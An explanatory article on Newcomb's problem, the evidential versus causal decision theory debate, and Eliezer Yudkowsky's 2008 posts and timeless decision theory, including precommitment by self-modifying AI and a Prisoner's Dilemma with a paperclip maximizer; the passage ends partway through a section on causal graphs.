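# Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 posts on Newcomb's problem and decision theory

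## Newcomb's problem and the debate over it before 2008

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything about its situation. It offers two options, and two respectable rules for choosing between them give opposite answers. In January 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, argued on the blog Overcoming Bias that a rational agent should pick the option most decision theorists reject, because the people who pick it end up richer. His later posts that year applied the same outlook to other puzzles, and in 2010 he released a manuscript on timeless decision theory, the theory behind them. Philosophers had been arguing over the problem for almost forty years by 2008, and Yudkowsky's argument is hard to understand without knowing that debate.

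### The problem and where it came from

Two boxes stand in front of you. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected you to two-box. You know all of this, and nobody will touch the contents before you choose.

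| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky (2008) named the predictor Omega and made it a superintelligence from another galaxy that had been right in all 100 observed games. In earlier versions, the predictor had been a being from another planet or God, and the payoffs were the same.

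William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought of the problem in 1960 but never published it. The physicist Gregory Benford, who worked with him, recalls in Wolpert and Benford (2010), *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, that Newcomb meant it as a test of his own ideas and would himself take one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) reports that the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of the problem through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin Kruskal, at a cocktail party that Nozick later called the most consequential he had attended. Nozick wrote about the problem in his dissertation and first published it in 1969, in the article "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". (Yudkowsky's post mentions "Newcomb's original essay"; he presumably meant Nozick's.)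 Both boxes were opaque in Nozick's version, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out. Later versions use a transparent box for convenience. This doesn't change the problem, since you know what is in that box either way.

Martin Gardner introduced the problem to a wider public in his *Scientific American* column in July 1973. He received many letters and passed them to Nozick, whose reactions make up most of Gardner's 1974 follow-up column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. In the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 readers favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Thirteen thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some way of cheating, and four held that no such predictor could exist. Isaac Asimov wrote that he would take both boxes without hesitation, as a gesture in favour of free will. Nozick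 found that the people he asked split about evenly, with many on each side thinking the other side was just being silly.

### Two arguments for opposite choices

The usual case for one box is a calculation of expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works it through for a predictor who is right 90% of the time, whichever way you choose:

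- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000.

One-boxing has the higher expected value even if the predictor is much less accurate than that. If p is the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p on average, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 plus $1,000,000 × (1 − p). One-boxing is therefore worth more whenever p is above 50.05%. Many of Gardner's readers did this calculation and saw no puzzle left. It assumes that each extra dollar matters as much as the last. Someone who values money differently gets a different threshold, but almost certainly the same answer when the predictor is very reliable.

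The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on how accurate the predictor is. One act "dominates" another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Here the million is already in the opaque box or it is not. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not. Let q be the probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. Nozick illustrated the point by imagining that the far side of the opaque box is transparent and that someone has been staring into it for a week. That person can see that you would gain $1,000 by taking both.

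A two-boxer fully expects to find the opaque box empty and leave with $1,000, but still thinks that taking both boxes is the better act. Many of the people who wrote letters saw the two-boxer as trying to outwit the predictor, which Nozick thought was too simple. Some letter writers regretted that rational people would do worse here than irrational ones, the complaint behind the later taunt "why ain'cha rich?", but they still chose both boxes.

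Whether one act dominates another depends on how you divide up the possible states, which is a problem for the dominance argument. Suppose the columns of the table were "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is wrong" instead of "full" and "empty". Two-boxing would then pay $1,000 or $1,001,000, one-boxing would pay $1,000,000 or $0, and neither act would dominate. So anyone who relies on dominance needs to explain which division to use. A natural proposal is to apply dominance only where the probabilities of the states do not vary with the act, and otherwise to calculate expected value from the probability of each state given each act. That would favour one-boxing, because a full box is much more likely given that you take one box. Nozick formulated this proposal in his original essay and then rejected it.

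### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Its standard form comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Writing S for a state of the world, A for an act and u for the value of an outcome, the worth of an act is

V(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(S | A) × u(S and A),

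where P(S | A) is the probability of the state *given* that you perform the act. The one-boxer's sum above, with its 0.9 and 0.1, is an EDT calculation.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose expected causal effects are best. There are several versions. In the one due to David Lewis, as Huttegger presents it, the states are hypotheses about what depends causally on what, and the worth of an act is

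U(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(S) × u(S and A).

The only change is that P(S) replaces P(S | A). Your act cannot affect which of these hypotheses is true, so on this view it should not change the weight you give them in the sum, even if performing it would give you evidence about them. The two-boxer's calculation with a single fixed q is a CDT calculation.

A follower of CDT who expects to two-box puts the chance of a full box at 10%. She values two-boxing at $101,000, the same figure that EDT gives. But she values one-boxing at only $100,000, because she still uses the 10% chance, while a follower of EDT values it at $900,000, because a person who one-boxes would have a 90% chance of finding the box full. The two formulas give the same recommendation in ordinary decisions, where an act is evidence of good outcomes only because it causes them. A "Newcomblike problem" is one in which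 your choice is correlated with something your act does not cause, and there the recommendations can differ.

Wolpert and Benford trace the conflict to the puzzle's wording. In their analysis, a one-boxer takes the predictor's accuracy as given and treats the player as free to set the probability of each choice. A two-boxer takes the prediction as given and treats the player as free to choose regardless of it. The two assumptions cannot both hold in full, since a player who two-boxed three times out of four whatever the prediction would make a perfect predictor impossible. They conclude that the paradox combines two incompatible games, and that each answer is right for its own game. I doubt many two-boxers would accept this as a settlement, because EDT and CDT already differ on what a chooser should hold fixed.

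### The chewing-gum case and Nozick's question

Nozick rejected the evidential rule because of a case in which a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene for a painful disease that kills in a person's thirties, and the same gene brings a tendency towards scholarly life. The son has to choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and would somewhat prefer graduate school, but choosing it would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore play baseball to make an early death less likely. The son's choice is evidence about who his father is but has no effect on it.

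Philosophers more often discuss a version with smoking, known as the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, the 2010 manuscript, uses chewing gum instead and supplies death rates:

| | Carries the gene | Does not carry the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Does not chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

The gene makes people more likely to chew gum and far more likely to die. Chewing gum itself lowers the death rate by ten percentage points among carriers and by three among everyone else, so you do better to chew whether or not you carry the gene.

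The raw statistics make gum look harmful. Suppose that 90% of chewers carry the gene and only 10% of non-chewers do. About 81% of chewers then die, against about 20% of non-chewers. Someone who knows nothing else about their own genes and applies the EDT formula will give up gum, because abstaining is much better news. They lose some protection, and their genes stay the same. A follower of CDT chews, because the choice doesn't change the probability of having the gene. Nearly everyone agrees that chewing is right, which is why the case counts against EDT.

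Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". They argue that the gene can influence a deliberate choice only through something like a felt urge to chew. Once a person notices the urge and takes it into account, chewing gives them no further evidence of the gene, so EDT also favours chewing.

The philosopher Ellery Eells extended the defence by using an agent's knowledge of their own beliefs and desires in place of the urge. Huttegger explains that if this succeeds in Newcomb's problem, the choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains, and EDT also recommends two-boxing. That would be a drawback for a one-boxer. But the extension may not succeed. Brian Skyrms modelled the agent's deliberation step by step and found that it can end in indecision before reaching two-boxing.

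Nozick asked one-boxers what makes this kind of case different from Newcomb's. In both, the important fact was settled before the choice, and the act is only evidence about it. If it is foolish to give up graduate school for good news about your father, one-boxers need to explain why it is sensible to give up $1,000 for good news about a box. *Newcomb's problem*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, compares one-boxing to overeating to avoid the weight loss caused by a disease. Overeating does nothing about the disease, and on this view one-boxing is just as pointless.

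Nozick did not think the comparison settled the matter by itself. Whatever makes one case hard and the other easy might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who offers the parallel must explain why Newcomb's case seems less clear. He attempted that explanation in his original essay, where he defended two-boxing. He asked the same of one-boxers. One reader had written that the problem was equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and openly, which would make one-boxing obviously right. Nozick asked why, if so, it did not seem obvious.

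Some readers suggested that the choice really does affect the box, backwards in time. If it did, CDT would favour one-boxing too, and there would be no conflict. To make this harder to believe, Newcomb proposed a version in which the predictor leaves a slip of paper in the opaque box with an expression for some whole number, and you get the million only if the number is prime. It seems your choice could not make a number prime, but Nozick answered that a believer in backward causation need not say that it does, only that the choice affects which expression the predictor wrote. The standard problem does not need backward causation, since a predictor can be very reliable simply by knowing a lot about you. Timeless decision theory would later base the case for one-boxing instead on the reasoning that the predictor and the chooser have in common.

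### Yudkowsky before the posts

When Yudkowsky took up the problem in January 2008, he was blogging largely because, by his own account, he wrote very slowly in any other format. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and described his field as "self-modifying AI". His earlier *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* dealt with how to design an AI with benevolent goals. A program that can rewrite itself can also replace its decision rule, so for him the dispute between EDT and CDT had practical importance, because a designer would want to know which rule such a program would keep.

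Yudkowsky had by then held his view of Newcomb's problem for several years. On 20 May 2003, the programmer Hal Finney wrote on the Extropians mailing list that one-boxing was an irrational act that happened to pay better. In *Re: Status of Superrationality*, Yudkowsky (2003) replied that the act was rational and that game theorists had not yet recognized this. He wrote that the problem needed "a timeless formulation of decision theory". He also stated a rule he called the Golden Law: make each decision as if it controlled the output of the mathematical object that represents your way of deciding, not just your own body's behaviour.

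## January 2008: the argument that rational agents should win

Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, published on 31 January 2008, argues that "rational agents should WIN", where winning means getting whatever you value, including other people's happiness if you value that. He criticized people for treating a particular procedure, which he called a "ritual of cognition", as the standard of rationality and keeping to it even where it predictably leaves them worse off than people who ignore it.

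The post does not present a decision theory. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked one out but shelved it when he realized it would fill a small book. He knew the usual complaint that it is easy to argue for one-boxing in words but hard to develop coherent mathematics that supports it without absurd results elsewhere. He said the post was not "a knockdown criticism of causal decision theory". It makes several informal arguments of uneven strength, without clearly separating them.

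### Was two-boxing the dominant view?

Yudkowsky described two-boxing as "the dominant consensus in modern decision theory". The first large poll on the question came in November 2009, when PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed 931 philosophers. Its *Survey Results* for 2020 cover a larger group. Two posts on the forum LessWrong report the decision theorists' answers separately, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* for 2009 and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* for 2020.

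| | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, all philosophers | 931 | 21% | 31% |
| 2009, decision theorists | 31 | 26% | 61% |
| 2020, all philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| 2020, departments comparable to 2009 | 470 | 28% | 43% |
| 2020, decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |

Yudkowsky was right that two-boxing dominated among specialists, though "consensus" is a little strong when a fifth to a quarter of them one-boxed. Both specialist samples are small. Neither answer had a majority among philosophers in general. The overall figures for 2009 and 2020 are not directly comparable, because the 2009 total includes people who skipped the question or did not know the problem, the 2020 total excludes 714 such people, and respondents in 2020 could endorse more than one answer. Among those who picked a side, about 60% two-boxed in 2009, and about 60% did so at comparable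 departments in 2020.

### Precommitment and machines that rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky's first argument starts from something causal decision theorists accept. If you could bind yourself to one-boxing before Omega examines you, you should, because doing so would cause Omega to fill the box. An AI that can edit its own source code can easily bind itself, so a two-boxing AI that foresees Newcomb's problem will rewrite itself to one-box. If it expects Newcomblike problems without knowing which ones, it will need to become an agent that does well on them in general.

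In the 2010 manuscript, Yudkowsky called an agent "reflectively consistent" if it would not want to replace its own way of deciding. A follower of CDT who expects to meet Omega does want to replace hers, unless she values CDT for its own sake, whatever it costs her.

One-boxers can also use the argument to answer Nozick's question about what separates Newcomb's problem from the chewing-gum case. The two cases differ even by CDT's standards. A follower of CDT has a reason to bind herself in advance to one-boxing, but not to avoiding gum, since no resolution will change her genes.

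EDT has a similar difficulty, which Yudkowsky illustrated with a case he called Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters randomly give you one of two sodas. The first creates an unnoticed craving for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it will later receive $1,000,000. The second creates a craving for vanilla and carries no such reward. You then choose an ice cream, and choosing vanilla pays an extra $1,000. Of the people who chose chocolate, 90% had drunk the first soda, and of those who chose vanilla, 90% had drunk the second. After drinking, a follower of EDT chooses chocolate because that choice is evidence that she had the first soda. Before drinking, though, she would have committed herself to vanilla, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda she will get. Yudkowsky tried both puzzles on four friends who did not know Newcomb's problem. Three one-boxed, and all four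 settled on vanilla, one of them after first saying chocolate. He took this as a hint that ordinary intuition follows the best precommitment, but acknowledged that the sample was small.

The argument has two gaps. One is that CDT recommends the rewrite only if it comes before the prediction. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, similarly argues that a one-boxing plan has better causal consequences than a two-boxing plan if you evaluate them before the prediction, but worse ones if you evaluate them afterwards. An AI that learns of Omega only after Omega has scanned it has no causal reason to change, and in the classic problem you usually hear about the prediction only when the boxes are in front of you.

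The other gap is between adopting a disposition and acting on it. In Yudkowsky's own example, a superintelligence that can read your thoughts offers you $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B, and will kill your daughter unless you choose by alphabetical order without considering the consequences. If you can rewrite yourself to choose that way, you obviously should. But Yudkowsky did not conclude that alphabetical choice is more rational than weighing consequences. Wanting to become a different sort of agent therefore does not show that your present way of choosing is irrational. To reach that conclusion about CDT, he had to show that Newcomb's problem, unlike the alphabetical one, is a fair test.

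### What Omega rewards

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two of the founders of causal decision theory, had argued in 1978 that Newcomb's problem is not a fair test. They held that if someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich, but this doesn't show how anyone should choose.

Yudkowsky replied by contrasting Omega with two other beings. One rewards people who carry a certain gene, whatever they choose. The other rewards people who list their options in English and take the last in alphabetical order, but gives nothing to someone who picks the same option for a different reason. Omega puts the million dollars in the box for anyone it expects to one-box, whatever their reasoning, even if it is superstition.

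In the manuscript, Yudkowsky turned this into a definition. A problem is "decision-determined" if the outcome depends on nothing about you except what you decide, or are going to decide, in choices you really face. It is "action-determined" if the outcome depends only on what you have already done. No rule does better than CDT on action-determined problems. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the prediction comes first. (Strictly, Nozick's original version is neither: his predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees that you will flip a coin. Yudkowsky assumed that feature away.)

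Greene agrees that the predictor does not reward irrationality as such, since a game that did would have a different condition for payment. But he reads Gibbard and Harper as making a weaker claim, that the predictor rewards one particular act and that this act happens to be irrational. Yudkowsky's comparison does not answer that claim, because it shows that Omega is not prejudiced against a way of thinking but leaves open whether the choice Omega rewards is rational.

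The definition also doesn't settle which problems are fair. A causal theorist can argue that a fair game pays people for what they do, and that being paid for someone's forecast of you is a kind of luck. Yudkowsky conceded that this has "a scent of justice". He answered that people constantly treat us according to their guesses about what we will do. For example, a driver may have to guess whether a stranded hitchhiker will keep a promise to pay. A decision rule that ignores those guesses will do worse in real life, whether or not that is fair.

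### Rachel's envy

The post's fullest reply from causal decision theorists is a passage Yudkowsky quoted from the philosopher James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). In Joyce's version of the problem, a psychologist offers you $1,000 on Monday. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he expected you to refuse. Irene refuses and is rich. Rachel takes the $1,000, finds no million in her account, and has to explain why she isn't rich.

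Rachel answers that she is the type who takes the money and that the psychologist knew it. The million was never there for her, so $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel admits that she does, and Irene thinks this settles the argument. Joyce disagrees, because Irene was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel was choosing between nothing and $1,000. Rachel envies Irene's options, but if she had them, she would still take the extra $1,000.

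Yudkowsky answered that you should never end up envying someone else's "mere choices", a principle he treated as part of the definition of rationality. You may envy their genes or their cheerful temperament. But Rachel wishes only that she were disposed to choose differently, and nothing prevents her from choosing differently, so his advice was "Just do the act you envy."

This reply depends on what counts as Irene's choice. If it is only her refusal on Monday, Rachel does not envy it, because refusing with no million in the account would leave her with nothing. If it is the fact that Irene was, on Friday, a person who would refuse, Rachel does envy it, but on the causal view she can't do anything about it on Monday. Yudkowsky deliberately declined to separate the two. He treated the kind of decision you make as a single fact about you, which the psychologist reads on Friday and you act out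 on Monday. If that fact is up to you on Monday, the principle refutes Rachel's argument. Joyce would deny that it is, so the principle alone gives him no reason to change his mind.

### Starting from the money

Yudkowsky also suggested looking first at which agents leave with the most money, and then working out from them what "reasonable" should mean. This reverses the usual order, in which philosophers begin with an idea of the reasonable choice and then ask whether reasonable people get rich.

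Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, had already given the two-boxers' answer to the taunt in his title. They never had a choice about the million, he wrote, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He then asked whether a predictor could embarrass one-boxers in the same way by rewarding whichever choice EDT calls irrational. He showed that it could not, because once the predictor convincingly announces that a choice will pay a million, making that choice becomes excellent news and EDT recommends it. Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff, in which two-boxers can consistently maintain that the money proves nothing and one-boxers that it proves a great deal.

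Looking at the winners is not a reliable general method, as the chewing-gum case shows. People who avoid gum live longer on average because most of them lack the gene, and it would be a mistake to copy them. Yudkowsky accepted this in the manuscript and added that even a perfect historical record can mislead. Suppose everyone who took vaccine B was sick for a month, and everyone who took vaccine A was sick for a week. If all the people who took B had one genotype, a person with another genotype might still do best with B. You need to know how a problem produces its payoffs before you can learn anything from the winners. His restriction to decision-determined problems is meant to ensure this, so the argument from money relies on the same disputed standard of fairness.

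The slogan could also be misread to mean that anyone who gets rich, even by winning the lottery, was rational. In the manuscript, Yudkowsky counted a loss against an agent only if the agent loses systematically and can foresee the loss. The title of a post of 3 April 2009, "Rationality is Systematized Winning", restated the slogan with the same emphasis on method over single results. The shorter form remained in use, however. When LessWrong readers reread the old posts, *[SEQ RERUN] Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* reprinted a summary containing the sentence "Rationalists should win."

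### Raising the stakes

Yudkowsky suggested that two-boxing may be easy to recommend only when the money is imaginary. In one of his examples, your daughter has a disease that kills 90% of patients. Box A contains a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and box B may contain one with a 95% chance. In another, an asteroid is approaching, box A contains a deflector that works 10% of the time, and box B may contain one that always works. He wrote that if you would then wish with all your might that taking only B were reasonable, you should change your idea of what is reasonable. He also asked whether a two-boxer would spend an extra hour searching for a convincing argument to one-box. It would be odd to hope that an argument succeeds because you would benefit from believing it, when the purpose of reasoning is to find out which choice is best.

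These cases are useful against someone who two-boxes out of loyalty to an idea of reasonableness and cares little about the result. They have little force against a sincere follower of CDT, who thinks the contents of box B are already fixed. For her, higher stakes are more reason not to leave a possible cure behind. The new numbers don't help the one-boxer either. In the asteroid case, taking only B saves the Earth with probability p, where p is the predictor's accuracy, and taking both saves it with probability (1 − p) + 0.1 × p. EDT therefore favours one box only if the predictor is right more than about 52.6% of the time, compared with 50.05% in the original problem. Raising the stakes makes the choice more vivid but doesn't resolve the disagreement about what the choice can affect.

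### When you can see the million

Gibbard and Harper's strongest reply was a variant in which you open the opaque box and see what is in it before deciding whether to take the $1,000. In their story, a million people have played. Of these, 10,000 found $1 million in the box, and only 100 of those also took the $1,000. The other 9,900 explained that if they were the sort of people who would take it, they wouldn't be millionaires.

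According to both CDT and EDT, these people threw away $1,000. They could already see the million, so leaving the $1,000 brought no further good news. Yet the people who leave it are the ones who tend to become millionaires, so "why ain'cha rich?" applies to them just as well as in the original problem. Gibbard and Harper concluded that the argument must be flawed, since it leads to an absurd result here.

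A defender of EDT can argue that the comparison is unfair. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Chloe brings up Fred, a contestant who saw the million and left the $1,000. Erica saw an empty box in the same game, so Fred ended up far richer. Erica replies that it is unfair to compare their winnings, because she and Fred had different evidence and so faced different choices. She says it is fair to compare her winnings with Chloe's in the original game, because the two of them had the same evidence.

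Yudkowsky accepted the conclusion that Gibbard and Harper found absurd. He argued in the manuscript that an agent should leave the $1,000, because any agent able to bind or rewrite itself beforehand would arrange to do so. He thought this seemed absurd because people judge a new rule by whether it agrees with their present one, a test that would prevent anyone from ever changing rules. He imagined a woman named Abby whose brain has a fault that makes her pick the alphabetically first option whenever she has exactly four. Offered four lotteries, including an "eight percent chance of winning $100" and a "ninety percent chance of winning $10,000", she takes the eight percent chance, and it feels like the only sensible choice. She can find the fault by asking how well agents with other rules do. Our sense that it is mad to leave visible money behind might be a similar fault.

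Abby's case shows that a feeling of absurdity can be wrong, but a causal theorist can explain her mistake without comparing types of agent. Choosing the better lottery would have caused her to be richer on average. By contrast, a person who can already see the million in the box gains nothing more by leaving the $1,000. She benefits only from having been predictable, and that benefit is already in the box. Yudkowsky's position is consistent, but it requires leaving the $1,000 even then, which many one-boxers do not want to accept.

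### Comparing agents or comparing acts

Greene offers the most systematic defence of Yudkowsky's general outlook, and he describes the dispute as one about how to run an experiment. A pharmacist tests a drug by varying it, controlling for everything else, and recording how patients do. A decision theorist can do the same in a thought experiment. If you vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. If you vary the agent's decision theory and let the prediction change with it, agents whose theories recommend one-boxing earn far more, even when the boxes are transparent. Neither experiment favours giving up cigarettes in the smoking version of the chewing-gum case, because neither your act nor your theory affects whether you have the harmful condition.

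Greene prefers to test decision theories. He thinks it would be strange if being rational still made people do worse once we remove differences in ability, luck and accurate belief. That is a good reason to care about his experiment, but someone who thinks rationality concerns acts can accept all of his results and still two-box. His approach also doesn't go as far as Yudkowsky's. Greene says that if the prediction came before the agent was born, the experiment no longer tests the agent's decision theory, because adopting a theory can't influence that prediction.

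In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells argues for the other side with a game he calls Bluecomb. An observer puts the million in the opaque box if you have blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed players happen to one-box and green-eyed players two-box. The one-boxers get rich, but only because they had better opportunities, and each wastes $1,000 a round. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way. If the predictor uses a brain scan, it rewards people who have some neural property, which one-boxers tend to have.

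The comparison is convincing if the neural property merely accompanies the choice, as eye colour might, but much less so if the property is the reasoning that produces the choice, since the predictor is then responding to how you decide. Wells defines your circumstances as whatever your present act does not cause, and holds that nobody deserves credit or blame for their circumstances. One-boxers do have an unfair advantage under that definition, but a one-boxer has no reason to accept that definition. Gallow's characters run into the same difficulty. Erica repeats the EDT calculation by comparing the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers. Chloe insists on equal opportunities, so she repeats the CDT calculation by asking how each choice would do in the series of games that a two-boxer expects, where few of the boxes are full.

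Chloe's rule also has a problem in another game, where a predictor that is 80% reliable puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects you not to choose. Whichever door you choose, the other would have earned you more on average, so both choices break her rule. She eventually decides that rational choice is associated with creating wealth over the long run, which is different from ending up with the most.

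Wells also has a game in which he thinks everyone gets an equal chance and followers of EDT still end up poorer. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has guessed whether you will pay, and controls a light:

- If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects you to take it for free, the light is on.
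- If the box contains the bill and the predictor expects you to pay, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

You can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Once a follower of EDT has seen the light, she will pay for the box whether it is on or off. If the light is on, paying is a sign that the predictor expected her to pay, which would mean that the box contains the cheque. If it is off, taking the box for free is a sign that it contains the bill. She can foresee this, so she pays $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 a round on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free anyway, and gains $1,000 a round on average. Wells adds that neither of them has a way to bind herself, so the lack of one does not explain why the follower of EDT does worse.

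This argument does not work against Yudkowsky's kind of one-boxer. The coin alone determines what is in the box, so the best policy to settle on in advance is to take the box for free whatever the light shows. An agent who keeps to that precommitment will look, take the box for free, and earn as much as a follower of CDT. The same agent also one-boxes with Omega. Neither EDT nor CDT recommends both one-boxing and keeping the $2,000, and in January 2008 Yudkowsky had not published a rule that would produce both choices.

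## The later posts of 2008 and timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky did not publish an outline of such a rule until August 2009. In September 2008 he turned to the Prisoner's Dilemma, another puzzle in which people who choose the dominant option do worse than people who don't.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma without sympathy

In the usual story, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells, each facing a year in prison. Each can stay silent ("cooperate") or testify against the other ("defect"). Testifying takes one year off a prisoner's own sentence, whatever the other does, and adds two years to the other's. Two selfish prisoners therefore both testify and serve two years each. If both had stayed silent, they would have served one year each.

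In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on 3 September 2008, Yudkowsky called this story "fake" because it requires players who care only about their own sentences, and people can't become that selfish just because they are told to. Most of us would be uneasy about walking free while an accomplice served three years. Someone who would rather both stayed silent is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma and only needs to find out whether the other person feels the same way. One commenter showed algebraically that if both players gave equal weight to both payoffs, they would agree on the value of every outcome, and no set of payoffs could produce the dilemma.

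Yudkowsky therefore replaced the accomplice with a machine from another dimension whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips in its own universe. Four billion people have a fatal disease. The only substance that cures it can also be made into paperclips, and humans can produce it only by working with the machine. Each side then gets one chance to seize a larger share, but doing so destroys some of the substance. The two sides have never met and will never meet again, and the machine feels no pleasure or pain.

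| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Here most people really would prefer to defect while the other side cooperates, since it seems wrong to give up a billion lives for two paperclips. But if both sides defect, a billion fewer people survive than if both had cooperated. A commenter who taught game theory objected that textbooks already define the payoffs to include everything a player cares about. Yudkowsky answered that students won't absorb this until they see an example where it is true.

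He did not say in the post what he would choose. When some readers thought he favoured defecting, he replied, "I didn't say I would defect."

The problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. Defecting saves a billion more people whatever the machine does, just as taking the second box adds $1,000 whatever is in the first. The machine's cooperation saves two billion more people whatever you do, but if its choice tends to match yours, your defecting is a sign that it will defect too. Let p be the probability that the two choices match. Cooperating then saves 2p billion people on average and defecting saves 3 − 2p billion, so cooperating saves more when p is above 75%. A causal decision theorist rejects this calculation, as she does in Newcomb's problem, because your choice doesn't affect the machine's.

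### A hundred rounds

The next day Yudkowsky posted a version with 100 rounds and millions of lives at stake in each. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier to justify, because players can punish defection. One way to do this is "tit for tat", which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other side's previous move. But both sides know that round 100 is the last, so both defect in it because no punishment can follow. Cooperating in round 99 then earns no reward, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning leads back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. Two players who follow it save 100 million people, when they could have saved 200 million by cooperating in every round.

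Many people who accept defection in a single round reject it over a hundred rounds, and Yudkowsky thought this was inconsistent. Several commenters disagreed. Backward induction works only if each player is sure that the other will follow it, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on. If there is even a small chance that the opponent will cooperate in return, it is worth risking a round or two to find out, whereas in a single round you can't use what you learn. That is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it makes cooperation depend on doubts about the opponent. Yudkowsky asked what would happen between two superintelligences that had no such doubts.

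In the comments he said that, whether the game lasted one round or a hundred, he would cooperate with the paperclip maximizer if he thought it would one-box on Newcomb's problem with him as Omega. A machine that one-boxes chooses as though a good predictor's move depended on its own. If it also regards him as a good predictor, it will expect him to meet cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. He said he might switch to tit for tat if the machine turned out not to behave this way.

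The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already defended cooperation in a single round, under the name "superrationality". He argued that if both players are fully rational and know this about each other, they will reach the same answer, so only the two matching outcomes are possible, and mutual cooperation is the better one. Yudkowsky's condition is narrower, because it concerns how a particular opponent reasons and doesn't assume that all rational players think alike. It is also hard to check. Commenters pointed out that a paperclip maximizer might use a completely different procedure from ours, and that you couldn't rule this out without seeing its code. If the two decisions are unconnected, this argument gives you no reason to cooperate.

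### The theory behind the posts

In mid-2008 Yudkowsky had also written several posts on free will, arguing that your deliberation makes a difference even if the laws of physics fix everything you will do. "Thou Art Physics" argues that you are part of physics, so an outcome can depend on both physics and you. "Timeless Control" applies this to a future that is already fixed, arguing that your decision is one of the things that fix it. According to "Possibility and Could-ness", saying that someone could have acted otherwise means that they had the other act among their options while deliberating, which is compatible with determinism. "Causality and Moral Responsibility" argues that upbringing and education determine which person faces a choice, but that the choice is still up to that person. In August 2009, Yudkowsky wrote in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that timeless decision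 theory (TDT) had been the "hidden background" to that last argument, and that he had explained much of TDT's philosophy in such posts without naming the theory.

It is unclear exactly when Yudkowsky worked out the theory. The Golden Law of May 2003 already contains the central idea, and in January 2008 he said he had a theory but had shelved it. One commenter dated the theory to 2004. The idea may be that old, but the manuscript must have taken its present form later, because in it he discusses a 2007 article by the philosopher Andy Egan and recommends a 2007 book by the psychologist Paul Ekman.

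### Two calculators

TDT uses causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, in the version developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In one example, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, and each of these affects whether the sidewalk is wet. A wet sidewalk is evidence of rain, but not if you poured the water on it yourself. To represent pouring, you delete the arrows that lead into "wet", set it to "yes", and work out what follows. Pearl's followers call this surgery on the graph. CDT treats your own act as this kind of intervention, while EDT treats it as an observation, like seeing that the sidewalk is wet.

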